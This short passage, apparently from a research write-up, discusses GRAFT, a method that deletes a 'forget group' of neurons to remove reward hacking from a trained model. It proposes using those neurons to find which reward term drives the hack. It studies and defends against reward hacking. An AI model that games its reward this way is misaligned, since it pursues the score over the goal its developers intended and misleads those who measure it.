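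GRAFT removes the behaviour from one trained model but does not fix the reward. Training another model on the same reward without routing would produce the hack again. But the deleted neurons, the forget group, might help to find the fault. A designer could generate responses to the same prompts with and without the forget group, then score both sets on each term of the reward. A term that consistently favours the responses with the forget group would be a good candidate for retraining, even if the detector had missed some of the hacks.
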